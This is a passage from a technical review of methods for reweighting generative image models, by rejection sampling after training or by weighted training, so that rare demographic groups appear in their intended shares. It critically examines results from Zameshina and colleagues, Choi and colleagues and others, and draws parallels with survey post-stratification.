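One test of the premise itself comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained diffusion models and BigGAN on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, without prompts or guidance. They used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a set of real ones, then compared the share of images with each attribute. For face attributes with a fairly clear boundary, such as eyeglasses or a hat, the large diffusion model's shares were on average within 0.71 percentage points of the data's. For attributes that people see as a matter of degree, such as a big nose or an oval face, the gap was at least 3.25 points. BigGAN's shares differed from the data's considerably more, although its images scored almost as well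 on overall quality.

These averages ignore direction, so we can't tell from them whether rare attributes became rarer. They can also make a model look better than it is, because a difference of 0.71 points is trivial for a group with a 40% share but more than a third of a 2% share. Still, together with Maluleke and colleagues' finding that a face GAN kept the racial shares of its training data until they applied truncation, the averages suggest that reweighting may have little to correct in a good generator sampled without such adjustments.

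Truncation is a more promising case for Zameshina and colleagues' method because it pulls every output towards the average face. Faces far from the average should disappear together, so a group of unusual faces would probably decline along with the rare strata around it. The method relies on this shared decline, which seems likely with truncation. It seems less likely with a quality scorer, which might penalise features unrelated to being unusual.

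Other work on image models suggests that harmful associations are common. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used an existing method, ITI-GEN, to balance eight attributes one at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, across 26 prompts about occupations. In over 29% of cases, balancing one attribute made another less balanced. They also predicted such effects with a method close to computing the sum of *p*ⱼ*q*′ⱼ. For example, they generated images for each ethnicity, combined them in equal numbers and measured the resulting gender balance. In one case South Asian athletes came out mostly male, so balancing ethnicity made the gender balance worse. In another, more varied clothing made the emotions of librarians more varied too. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual effects of ITI-GEN.

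The 29% figure doesn't estimate how often unsupervised reweighting does harm, because Shukla and colleagues changed how the model generated images instead of discarding outputs, and they aimed for equal shares, whereas Zameshina and colleagues aim for the data's shares. Changing the target can reverse the estimated effect. When Shukla and colleagues replaced equal shares with the make-up of 48 real photographs of computer programmers, the estimated effect of diversifying clothing on the clothing bias itself went from +0.88 to −0.79 in one model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The programmers in the photographs mostly dressed informally, so more varied clothing moved the output away from that target.

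Zameshina and colleagues' argument implies that balancing the strata is less likely to harm an unlabelled group under some conditions, but it doesn't rule harm out. In a few of their own measurements, balancing made the results worse.

### What survey statisticians already knew

Survey researchers have the same problem when the people who answer differ from the population. In post-stratification, they divide people into cells, for example by age and region, and take each cell's population count from a census. They then weight each answer by that count divided by the number of respondents in the cell. This weight is proportional to *p*ⱼ/*p*′ⱼ. The training data corresponds to the population, the model's outputs to the respondents, and membership of C to a yes-or-no answer on the questionnaire.

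Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out when such weights help. Their formula for how much weighting changes an average is the covariance given above in other notation. The change is zero if the cells are unrelated either to who responds or to the answer. Weighting removes all the bias if the respondents in each cell are a random sample of that cell, which corresponds to *q*′ⱼ = *q*ⱼ. Otherwise, they caution, the weighted average can be further from the truth than the unweighted one, which is the harm case in the table.

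They summarise the typical effects as follows:

| Are the cells related to who responds? | Are they related to the answer? | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change | No change |
| Yes | No | No change | Rises |
| No | Yes | No change | Falls |
| Yes | Yes | Falls | Falls |

Little and Vartivarian then simulated surveys with ten cells, a sample of 400 people and a response rate of 52%. When the cells were strongly related to both response and answer, weighting cut the typical error from 7.0 to 1.1, for a quantity with a true mean of about 26. When the cells were strongly related to response but not to the answer, weighting increased the error from 1.1 to 1.7. Respondents and nonrespondents in the same cell always had the same expected answer, so the within-strata part was zero and the simulations can't show how often weighting makes bias worse.

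The extra variance matters less for a generator, which can always make more images, although the designer has to discard some draws. Little and Vartivarian's main advice is to choose cells that predict the answer and to treat predicting response as a secondary goal. This still applies to a generator, where it means putting features that predict group membership ahead of features on which the model is badly out of balance.

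A sample can also have balanced strata and still misrepresent a group within them. *Kpop* (2021) gives a survey example in which the sample already has the population's gender balance, so weighting by gender gives everyone the same weight. College-educated people are still over-represented among both women and men. Since college-educated women support the policy in question far more than everyone else does, the survey overstates support for it, and weighting by gender doesn't correct the error. A generator with perfectly balanced strata can under-represent C in the same way.

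Surveys have some remedies that generators lack. Little and Vartivarian suggest weighting only the answers for which weighting seems to reduce the error, although *Comment* (2007) points out that weights that depend on the answer can make a survey's results inconsistent with one another. A generator can't do this, because it either returns an image or discards it, and that decision affects every group the image belongs to. Researchers can also estimate how much bias might result from leaving a variable out of the weights. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) offers tools for this but stresses that they can't replace knowledge of the subject, and a designer has no such knowledge about a group they have never thought of.

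A designer who has a particular group C in mind can check whether reweighting would raise or lower its share. The change depends only on *p*ⱼ, *p*′ⱼ and *q*′ⱼ, so the designer can work it out by labelling a sample of the model's outputs and counting C in each stratum. The training data needs no labels, but judging whether the change is an improvement requires a target for C. The check works best with few strata, because a small group leaves few examples in each. If C makes up 4% of 1,000 labelled outputs, there are only about 40 examples of it to divide among the strata.

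## How much did reweighting help in the original experiments?

In Zameshina and colleagues' 2022 experiments, reweighting removed about two-thirds of the average diversity loss when they built the strata from the same ethnicity classifier that scored the results. When they used features from an emotion network instead, the best setting removed about 8%, and three of the 19 settings slightly increased the loss.

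### The 18 comparisons

Both results are averages over 18 comparisons between a baseline and a face generator that may be less diverse. The generator is PGAN with EvolGAN on top, and the baseline is either PGAN alone or the images PGAN learned from. Zameshina and colleagues ran EvolGAN with random search, local search, and CMA, a method that shifts its sampling towards latent vectors that have scored well. They ran each search with budgets of 10, 20 and 40 images, which makes nine generators and, with two baselines, 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they computed the diversity loss Δ over four ethnic classes before and after reweighting.

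The results they list don't quite follow this plan. Only six of the 18 comparisons use PGAN as the baseline, and none of those six involves random search. The other twelve use the training data as the baseline, and three of them have a budget of zero, which presumably means plain PGAN with no search. If so, those three should have the same diversity loss, but they have losses of 0.312, 0.314 and 0.343. A single comparison can therefore be off by a few hundredths from noise alone.

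It is also unclear what data PGAN was trained on. The captions describe the dataset as faces generated by StyleGAN2, so PGAN may have been trained on synthetic faces. But a later experiment in the same paper uses CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs.

Measured against the training data, PGAN with local search had a Δ of 0.339 to 0.350, hardly more than plain PGAN. With random search and a budget of 40, Δ was 0.738. The losses that reweighting had to repair therefore came almost entirely from PGAN itself in the local search comparisons, but mostly from quality selection in the comparison using random search with a budget of 40.

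### Strata close to the target groups

In the easier test, Zameshina and colleagues built the strata from the ethnicity classifier's outputs, one number for each of four classes. They used either two or all four outputs and divided each into three bins. The average diversity loss fell from 0.43 to 0.20 with two outputs and to 0.14 with four.

Results varied widely between comparisons. With two features, 25% to 96% of the original loss remained, and with four features, 7% to 64% remained. Four features did worse than two in four of the 18 comparisons.

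Some loss remains because the bins don't determine the class. A face can fall in the top third for two classes at once, so one stratum may contain both classes in the wrong proportions.

The large gains are also somewhat circular, because the strata and the score depend on the same classifier. If it mistakes a tanned face for a member of another class, both contain that mistake. The test confirms that the algorithm moves the classifier's labels towards their targets, as it mathematically must, but it is weaker evidence that a person would find the faces better balanced.

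### Strata from an emotion network

The harder test, which is closer to the method's purpose, used features from the emotion classifier. Zameshina and colleagues varied how many features they used and how finely they divided each one. The table gives the average diversity loss over the four ethnic classes after reweighting, compared with 0.431 without it. A dash marks a combination for which they report no result.

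| Features | 2 bins | 3 bins | 5 bins | 8 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.435 | 0.430 |
| 2 | – | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.403 | 0.428 | 0.427 |
| 10 | – | 0.395 | 0.423 | – |
| 20 | 0.419 | 0.401 | 0.432 | 0.428 |
| 80 | 0.419 | – | – | 0.428 |

Fifteen settings reduced the loss, one left it unchanged and three increased it. The best setting reduced it slightly, to 0.395, which raises the most underrepresented class from about 57% of its intended share to about 60%. For example, a class that should make up 5% of the faces would go from 2.8% to 3.0%. With four features from the ethnicity classifier, it would have reached 4.3%.

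The number of bins mattered more than the number of features. The four best results all used three bins, and no setting with five or eight bins got below 0.423. With two bins, 80 features did about as well as one. These results give little support to the researchers' advice to use as many variables as possible.

Strata with few samples can't be the only reason finer bins did worse, because the best setting has far more possible strata than several settings that barely helped.

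### Picking the best setting

Zameshina and colleagues tried 19 settings and chose the one with ten features and three bins because it had the lowest diversity loss, the same measure they then used to report its success. The best of 19 results usually reflects a little luck. They recognised this problem and reran the setting from scratch, and the average was again 0.395. If luck had produced most of the gain, the second result would probably have been closer to 0.431.

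The three plain PGAN results suggest a typical error of about 0.017 in one comparison, which would shrink to about 0.004 in an average of 18 if the errors were independent. The errors aren't fully independent, because twelve of the comparisons share the same training data, but noise is still unlikely to explain the average drop of 0.036. Noise could easily explain the three increases, none of which exceeds 0.004, and the smallest improvement.

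The rerun doesn't show that the setting would work elsewhere, because it used the same 18 comparisons and the same classifier. A setting that happened to suit these faces would have done well both times. The researchers don't say whether they generated new images for the rerun or only picked ten features again. The rerun's caption lists the ethnicity classifier's outputs as the strata, but this must be a mistake, because that classifier has only four outputs and the setting needs ten.

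A more practical difficulty is that picking the best setting requires labels. Zameshina and colleagues needed a classifier for the target groups to find that ten features and three bins worked best. A designer without one would have to guess, and the average over all 19 settings is 0.421, a reduction of about 2%.

### Faces with low aesthetic scores

In another test, Zameshina and colleagues reversed the roles, using the ethnicity classifier's outputs as strata for a target group unrelated to ethnicity. They describe this group in three different ways. In the text it is "class E", which by their own definitions should be the faces outside the bottom fifth in aesthetic score. In the caption the targets are emotions, for which they also use the letter E. An appendix repeats nine of the results to the last digit, but there the group is class F, the bottom fifth in aesthetic score, and the strata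 come from the emotion features.

Class F fits the numbers best. With random search and a budget of 40, the group lost 88% of its share. Selecting for image quality could plausibly remove most of the least attractive pictures, but it would be unlikely to remove most of the more attractive ones. If the targets were emotions, the scores would be less reliable, since *Face expression and ethnic recognition* reports only 72% accuracy for its expression classifier on held-out photographs.

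This test compared the nine EvolGAN variants with PGAN, using eight bins per feature. The average diversity loss fell from 0.59 without reweighting to 0.57 with one feature, 0.55 with two, and 0.54 with three or four. Reweighting made five of the 36 individual results worse, four with one feature and one with two.

The largest relative increase in Δ was 3.8%, from 0.108 to 0.112, for local search with a budget of 10, where Δ was already small. The same generator had the largest relative improvement, down to 0.076 with four features. Reweighting repaired little of the damage where it was severe. If the group made up 20% of PGAN's faces, random search with a budget of 40 cut its share to 2.5%, and reweighting with four features raised it only to 3.1%.

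It is debatable whether reweighting should bring this group back, since quality selection is meant to remove such pictures. Zameshina and colleagues report no quality scores for the reweighted faces, so we don't know how much image quality, if any, was lost in recovering diversity.

### One small group

The supplementary test measures only the share of Black faces, which was 4.80% before EvolGAN's selection. Zameshina and colleagues reweighted the selected faces with 16 strata, using four face-recognition features that they either picked at random or chose for their correlation with the target group. The table shows five of the eleven selection sizes.

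| Faces selected | Black share after selection | Reweighted, random features | Reweighted, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.97% | 3.09% | 2.58% |
| 200 | 2.47% | 2.69% | 2.07% |
| 300 | 2.39% | 2.34% | 2.45% |
| 450 | 3.58% | 3.90% | 3.70% |
| 600 | 3.31% | 3.56% | 3.40% |

Random features raised the Black share in ten of the eleven cases and recovered about 9% of the shortfall on average. The correlated features raised it in only seven and, on average, very slightly widened the shortfall. This is surprising, because features that carry information about a group ought to be better at restoring its share.

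We can't tell much about why from so few faces. About 3% of 100 faces is three faces, so the rise from 2.97% to 3.09% reflects slightly larger weights on about three images. The 16 strata contain only about six selected faces each on average, so their estimated frequencies are very rough. This may be why the correlated features failed at the three strictest selections, where the estimates are worst, but the group may also have actually been more common in strata that the selection had enlarged.

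Ten successes out of eleven is weaker evidence than it sounds because the cases overlap. The 100 best faces are also among the 150 best, and so on, so the same few Black faces recur across cases. The researchers don't say whether they picked new random features each time. Repeating the test with many random sets of four features would have shown how much the result depends on which features are chosen.

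### Does reweighting ever make things worse?

Zameshina and colleagues are inconsistent about whether reweighting ever made results worse. They describe the method as designed to be "(almost) never" detrimental and call harmful cases rare in the aesthetics test, but they write in their conclusion that it never degraded performance, even with unrelated variables.

| Target groups | Source of the strata | Results | Worse than without reweighting | Average share of the loss removed |
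|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ethnic classes | Ethnicity classifier | 36 | 0 | about 60% |
| Four ethnic classes | Emotion network | 19 | 3 | 2% |
| Low aesthetic scores (probably) | Ethnicity classifier | 36 | 5 | 7% |
| Black faces | Random face-recognition features | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Black faces | Correlated face-recognition features | 11 | 4 | −1% |

Thirteen of the 113 results are worse, so "never" is wrong, but "rarely" fairly describes most of these tests. In the appendix on low aesthetic scores, the researchers repeat the stronger claim because none of the nine results there exceeds 100% of the original loss. But all nine use four features, and the five harmful results used one or two. In the supplement, they acknowledge that correlated features failed in the hardest cases. They say random features always helped, but with 300 faces selected, those features lowered the Black share from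 2.39% to 2.34%.

Most of the harm is tiny, and that decline amounts to less than one face. The correlated features did more harm at the three strictest selections, where they cut the Black share by a further 13% to 19%. Each of those cases includes only three to five Black faces, so the results are a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of the harm.

The averages may hide further harm. Each of the 19 emotion results averages 18 comparisons, some of which could have become worse while the average improved, and Δ measures only the worst-served class in each. Zameshina and colleagues do not report a control in which they shuffled the features among the faces before reweighting, so that the features carried no information about anyone. This control would have been useful because any change in Δ would have been noise.

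### Can the classifier detect gains this small?

Most of these gains are only a few percent, and a classifier can misjudge a group's share by more than that. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label about 9,000 images from each of two face GANs by gender and by whether the hair was black. They compared these labels with the output of four classifiers. The classifiers' estimates of a group's share were off by 4.98% to 17.13% of the true share, and the smallest error came from a classifier with about 97% accuracy. They point out that some earlier fairness methods had reported improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%.

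That comparison slightly overstates the error in before-and-after tests, because part of the error cancels when the same classifier scores both versions. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of Black faces and mistakes 2% of other faces for Black ones. If the true share falls from 5% to 2.5%, the measured share falls from about 6.7% to 4.3%, so a true loss of 50% is measured as 35%. Constant errors like these make both the loss and the gain from reweighting look smaller than they are, but they can't show a gain when there was none.

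Teo and colleagues treat a classifier's error rates as constant. Reweighting could change those rates, because it changes which kinds of faces appear, and a classifier may do worse on some kinds than on others. Such a change hardly matters for the gains from the ethnicity classifier's own outputs, but it could account for some of the smallest gains from unrelated features.

### Untested uses

Zameshina and colleagues tested reweighting only on faces generated by GANs. EvolGAN had already worked on cats, horses and artworks, so other generators were available, but they didn't test reweighting on those, or on text or sound. The version they published at GECCO 2022, a conference on evolutionary computation, is four pages long, and the work reads as a first demonstration.

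They also never tested reweighting with a context, such as a low-resolution photograph to sharpen. The 18 comparisons they call "contexts" are pairs of a baseline and a generator, not inputs from a user. Their experiments on returning several images did use pixelated faces, but those tested other methods. They therefore have no experimental support for their claim that reweighting also fits requests with a context.

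Later work hasn't tested the unlabelled version on newer kinds of model. Vérine and colleagues applied the rejection step to face images from two versions of a diffusion model, but they used gender itself as the strata.

Zameshina, the 2022 work's first author, later moved on to diffusion models with a different method. *Diverse Diffusion* (Zameshina, Teytaud and Najman, 2023) made Stable Diffusion's images more varied by drawing random latent vectors until the vectors in a batch were far enough apart. Like the earlier method, this needs no labels. Combinations of ethnicity and gender that had appeared in fewer than 60% of batches generally appeared more often, in some cases up to 2.4 times as often, though results for Hispanic faces were partly worse. These figures count the batches that contain at least one member of a group, not the group's share of all images, so they can't show whether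 reweighting by strata would have restored that share.

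## Can the reweighting be done during training instead?

Reweighting can be done during training if the designer has the training data and can retrain the model. Training a generative model reduces its average loss over the training examples, where the loss on each example measures how badly the model fits it. Multiplying one example's loss by 5 has the same effect as adding four extra copies of that example to the training data. The model therefore learns a shifted distribution. Drawing some examples more often during training shifts the distribution in the same way. After training, each output takes one draw, and nothing has to be discarded.

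With labels, the weights are easy to find. Suppose 90% of the training faces are women and the designer wants half. Each woman's face then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each man's face gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. As in the rejection rule, each weight is the target frequency divided by the actual frequency, but the actual frequency now comes from the training data. Finding such weights without labels is hard.

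### Weights from a reference set

In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2020), Choi, Grover and colleagues use a small, unlabelled reference set that already has the make-up the designer wants. They train a classifier to predict whether an image comes from the reference set or the larger, biased training set, and turn its outputs into weights.

Let *p*_ref(*x*) and *p*_bias(*x*) be the densities of an image *x* in the two collections, and let a fraction π of the classifier's training images come from the reference set. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier gives *x* this probability of coming from the reference set:

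$$c(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{bias}}(x)}$$

Dividing *c*(*x*) by 1 − *c*(*x*) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers from both collections, the first factor is 1 and the weight is the classifier's odds. In the example above, with a balanced reference set, the best classifier gives a man's face a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, which is odds of 5. A woman's face gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, which is odds of 0.56. Gender labels would have given the same weights, but the classifier was trained without them.

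The generator then trains on both collections, with each image from the biased set weighted by *w*(*x*) and each image from the reference set weighted by 1. Since *p*_bias(*x*) times *w*(*x*) equals *p*_ref(*x*), both parts of the loss push the model towards the reference distribution.

The method needs no strata, so the designer doesn't have to guess which features to use or handle a rapidly growing number of cells. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two collections, including differences the designer doesn't care about. If the reference photographs came from a better camera, sharp pictures would get higher weights, as would pictures of underrepresented people. Choi and colleagues did not face this problem in their main experiments because they drew both collections from the same dataset.

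The weights also work only if the biased set contains at least some examples of everything in the reference set, because weighting can't add a missing group.

### Fairness discrepancy

To score the results, Choi and colleagues defined the fairness discrepancy, which is the distance between the group shares in the reference distribution and those in the model's output:

$$f=\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[p(u\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[p(u\mid x)]\,\Big\rVert_2$$

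Here *p*_θ is the model's distribution and *p*(*u* | *x*) is the probability a separate classifier assigns to image *x* belonging to group *u*. If the classifier gives each image a single label, *f* is the Euclidean distance between the target group shares and the shares in the model's output. For a target of 50% and 50% and an output of 90% and 10%, *f* is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57.

This measure works well for groups of similar size but barely changes when a small one disappears. If a group with a 4.64% share disappears and the largest group takes its place, the fairness discrepancy is only 0.07, whereas the diversity loss Δ would be 1.

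Choi and colleagues tested the weights on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They used the labels only to build the biased and reference sets and to score the output. One biased set was 90% women and another was 80%. A third, which tested gender and hair colour together, had equal numbers of men and women, but only about 15% of the people had black hair. The reference sets had equal shares of each group and ranged from 10% to 100% of the size of the biased set. The generator was BigGAN, a large GAN.

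Compared with giving every image the same weight, reweighting cut the fairness discrepancy by an average of 49.3% for the set with 90% women, 23.9% for the set with 80%, and 32.5% for the set unbalanced in hair colour. The paper's figure of "up to 34.6%" seems to be the average of the hair-colour result and the mean of the two gender results. Reweighting also beat a simpler alternative, giving the model a label for the collection each image came from, by 25.0% in the first test but only 4.4% in the two-attribute test.

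The two-attribute classifier was also less accurate than Choi and colleagues suggest. They call its loss of 0.654 "very close" to the best possible loss of 0.619. But a classifier that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.693, so theirs achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement on guessing. It did much better in the test with 90% women, with a loss of 0.605 against a best possible 0.591.

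Image quality fell slightly. Choi and colleagues also warn that the images can become less varied even as the groups become balanced, because the model learns to generate more minority faces from few examples. When 90% of the images in the data show women, the remaining tenth carry half of the total weight.

### Who chooses the reference set?

Choi and colleagues call their approach weakly supervised. It doesn't require anyone to label individual faces, but someone has to decide that a particular collection is representative. They suggest that organisations such as the World Bank, which sample carefully, could supply such a collection.

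A badly chosen reference set can introduce bias where there was none. In *The Benefits and Risks of Transductive Approaches for AI Fairness*, Razzak, Kirsch and Gal (2024) applied the same weights to a diffusion model whose training data had equal numbers of men and women. With a reference set that was 90% women, the classifier gave men lower weights and the generated male faces got worse. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 7.2, against 6.17 with a balanced reference set. The researchers don't report the gender shares of the output, but the weights would probably move those towards 90% women as well.

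The reference set also determines which problem the method can solve. If a designer is happy with the training data and uses a sample of it as the reference set, every weight should be 1 and nothing changes. So these weights can correct skewed data, but not a model's tendency to underproduce what is rare in its data, which is the problem Zameshina and colleagues started from.

### When the reference set is small

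The weights become unreliable when the reference set is small or very different from the training data. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain why with two bell curves of width 1, centred on *m* and −*m*. The true ratio between them at a point *x* is exp(2*mx*), which a simple classifier could learn exactly from enough data. But if the curves are far apart, a finite sample may contain no points on the wrong side of zero. About one point in 740 falls there at *m* = 3, and about one in 3.5 million at *m* = 5. Without such points, the classifier can separate the samples perfectly, and training pushes it towards infinite confidence and extreme ratios. To avoid this, they map both datasets into a shared feature space where they lie closer together, and estimate the ratio there.

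Um and Suh (2023), in *A Fair Generative Model Using LeCam Divergence*, drop the weights and instead penalise the generator for differing from the reference set. Writing *P*_G for the generator's distribution, they minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,D_f(P_{\text{bias}}\,\Vert\,P_G)+\lambda\,\mu\sum_x\frac{(P_{\text{ref}}(x)-P_G(x))^2}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)+P_G(x)}$$

The first term is the usual GAN objective, which keeps images close to the large training set. The sum is the LeCam divergence, μ sets its scale, and λ sets how much balance matters relative to realism. The sum is at most 2, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit. A second discriminator estimates the second term by comparing generated images with the reference set.

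Um and Suh compared the approaches on CelebA with 90% women in the training data. The table gives the fairness discrepancy for several reference set sizes relative to the training set.

| Reference set | Equal weights | Reference set only | Weights of Choi and colleagues | LeCam penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.495 | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| 10% | 0.554 | 0.115 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| 5% | 0.559 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.118 |
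| 2.5% | 0.566 | 0.150 | 0.237 | 0.129 |
| 1% | 0.576 | 0.455 | 0.344 | 0.146 |

With a 1% reference set (about 675 images), these figures correspond to roughly 9% men with equal weights, 26% with the density-ratio weights and 40% with the LeCam penalty. Male faces were best with equal weights (an FID of 15.9), followed by the penalty (23.1) and the density-ratio weights (31.5). Training on the reference set alone produced fairly balanced output at most reference set sizes, but the images were poor.

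The LeCam divergence explains only part of the gain in balance. With a 10% reference set, Um and Suh also tried four other divergences as the penalty, and all four gave a lower discrepancy (0.047 to 0.087) than the weights did (0.104). LeCam's advantage was clearer in image quality.

The equal-weights column also gives some evidence of mode collapse. Adding a 25% reference set makes the combined training data 82% women, but a discrepancy of 0.495 means about 85% of the output was women. At every reference set size, the share of women was 1 to 3 percentage points higher in the output than in the training data.

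### Diffusion models need more than a weight

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by training on images with varying amounts of noise added. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) first tried Choi and colleagues' method on diffusion models, giving each image one fixed weight. On a set of faces that was 80% women, the classifier was so confident that over 75% of the biased images got weights below 0.01, so the model learned almost entirely from the small reference set. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, a standard image collection altered to make some classes rare, fixed weights with a 5% reference set gave a worse FID (15.79) than no weights (12.99).

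They solve this by estimating the ratio separately at each noise level. Noise makes the two collections overlap, so a classifier can no longer separate them perfectly and its odds become more accurate. In a two-dimensional test, the total error was 39.1% of the error with a fixed ratio.

However, a weight that depends only on the noisy image cannot correct the bias by itself. For each noisy image, the model learns the score, which is the direction in which images become more probable. At a given noisy image such a weight multiplies every possible loss by the same number, so the answer with the lowest loss is still the biased one. Kim and colleagues therefore also change the answer that the model has to learn, using the identity

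$$\nabla\log p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t)=\nabla\log p^t_{\text{bias}}(x_t)+\nabla\log w^t(x_t)$$

where *x*ₜ is an image at noise level *t* and *w*ᵗ is the ratio at that level. The last term is a correction that points away from what the biased data overrepresents. They proved that a model trained with both the weight and the correction learns the score of the reference distribution, provided the ratio is exact.

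The weight contributed little in their experiments. With a 5% reference set on CIFAR-10, the FID was 12.99 with neither part, 13.27 with the weight alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both. With a 25% reference set, the correction alone did slightly better than both together. The correction is therefore the most effective part of the method, and although it still comes from the density ratio, it is not reweighting in the ordinary sense.

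The CelebA experiment used four groups, defined by gender and black hair, with a target of 25% for each. The diversity loss was 0.48 for a model trained on the biased data alone, 0.32 with fixed weights and 0.20 with the new method. The uncorrected model didn't make the rare groups rarer. Women with black hair went from 11.5% of the original data to 13.0% of the model's output, and men with black hair went from 12.4% to 14.2%. This fits the earlier evidence that good diffusion models, sampled without guidance, roughly keep the proportions of their training data.

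### Weights from the model's own failures

A model that does drop rare images can be corrected without a reference set, using its own training data as the target. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, noticed that a GAN's discriminator is already the classifier this requires. Its odds estimate how many times more common an image is in the data than in the output. They take the logarithm of the odds:

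$$\text{LDR}(x)=\log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}\approx\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

*D*(*x*) is the discriminator's probability that *x* is real, and *p*_g is the generator's distribution. If *D*(*x*) is 0.5, the log ratio is 0 and the generator produces such images as often as they occur in the data. If *D*(*x*) is 0.8, the odds are 4, so such images are four times as common in the data as in the output.

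A single reading is unstable because the discriminator keeps changing during training. Lee and colleagues therefore record the log ratio of every training image at 50 points and compute its mean (LDRM) and variance (LDRV). An image's score is

$$s(x)=\text{LDRM}(x)+k\sqrt{\text{LDRV}(x)}$$

A high mean identifies images that the generator persistently fails to produce. They argue that the variance helps to find minorities because the discriminator is trained on few examples of a minority's features, so its output for them fluctuates more. The constant *k* sets how much this fluctuation counts, and it ranged from 0.3 to 5 in their experiments.

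The GAN trains normally for the first 80% of training. For the rest, it samples training images in proportion to their scores, but never samples one image more than 50 times as often as another. This makes high-scoring images more common in the output than in the data, so Lee and colleagues correct the frequencies with rejection sampling. The full method therefore still needs extra draws at generation.

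The Self-Diagnosing GAN had its most striking result on handwritten digits, of which 99% were red and 1% green. It learned to produce green digits, while an ordinary GAN and four other methods did not. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct each method's generated images, then measured its error in reconstructing real green digits. The error was 0.224 for the Self-Diagnosing GAN, 0.838 for the ordinary GAN and at least 0.81 for the others. When 10% of the digits were green, the ordinary GAN could already make them, and the Self-Diagnosing GAN reduced the error only from 0.218 to 0.197.

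The gains were smaller on real faces. The table shows seven rare attributes in CelebA and how much of each shortfall the method recovered.

| Attribute | Share in data | Ordinary GAN | Self-Diagnosing GAN | Shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 4.85% | 2.31% | 3.60% | 51% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.51% | 3.30% | 4.05% | 23% |
| Bald | 2.24% | 0.68% | 0.84% | 10% |
| Grey hair | 4.20% | 2.27% | 2.37% | 5% |
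| Pale skin | 4.30% | 0.35% | 0.45% | 3% |
| Double chin | 4.67% | 0.44% | 0.52% | 2% |
| Moustache | 4.16% | 0.16% | 0.23% | 2% |

Every attribute improved, but the diversity loss over all seven fell only from 0.96 to 0.95 because moustaches remained rare. Photographs with hats had much higher scores than those without, so the GAN drew them about 1.7 times as often. Pale skin had almost the same average score as other skin, yet its share rose by nearly a third. Something other than the scores must have caused that increase, perhaps the final rejection step or a general improvement in the generator.

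The shortfalls may be exaggerated. Lee and colleagues measured the shares with classifiers that were over 95% accurate, but for six of these seven attributes, a classifier that never detected the attribute would also be over 95% accurate. A classifier that often misses moustaches would make them look rarer in the output than they are.

### Rare people and broken pictures

A score of this kind would be high for bad photographs as well as rare people, because the generator also fails to reproduce corrupted images and those with odd crops or cluttered backgrounds. Lee and colleagues found that their highest-scoring images had unusual backgrounds or shapes. On CelebA, the share of generated images that looked realistic fell from 0.68 to 0.64 for one GAN, while the share of real images that the GAN could roughly match rose from 0.44 to 0.48. The limit of 50 on the sampling ratio keeps outliers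 from dominating the samples, but it also limits how much very rare groups can be upweighted.

The method in *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation* (Song, Gim and Choi, 2025) has the same weakness. It uses flow matching, in which a model learns to move random noise along paths that end at images. It pairs noise with images using unbalanced optimal transport, which can underrepresent images that are hard to reach. Each image gets a majority score *s*, which is high if the pairing overrepresents the image and low if it underrepresents it. Training then weights the image by *s*⁻ᵏ.

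They proved that *k* = 1 gives back exactly the data's distribution, so the weight then only undoes the bias that the pairing introduced. Larger values overcorrect, multiplying each image's frequency by a factor proportional to *s*^−(*k*−1), where *s* is the image's score. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and has a score of 0.5, while everyone else's score is just above 1. With *k* = 2, the group's share would rise to nearly 10%, but a corrupted photograph with a score of 0.1 would also become about ten times as frequent. Researchers originally valued this kind of pairing because it leaves out outliers, but weighting by the inverse of the score brings them back.

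On long-tailed CIFAR-10, where the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, the method lowered the FID from 14.57 to 11.03. On the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, the FID fell from 31.86 to 18.40. These large improvements required neither labels nor a reference set. However, FID combines image quality and variety in one score, so a designer can't use it to see which groups gained.

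### Training or rejection?

| | Rejection after training | Reweighting during training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | *R* draws per output, for as long as people use the model | Another full or partial training run, then usually one draw per output |
| Requirements | The model's outputs and target frequencies for the strata | The training data and the means to train the model |
| A new target | New keep probabilities | New training |
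| Accuracy | Exact for the strata if the frequencies are right | Depends on the weights and on how well the model learns from them |
| A group that is in the data but missing from the output | Cannot return | Can return |

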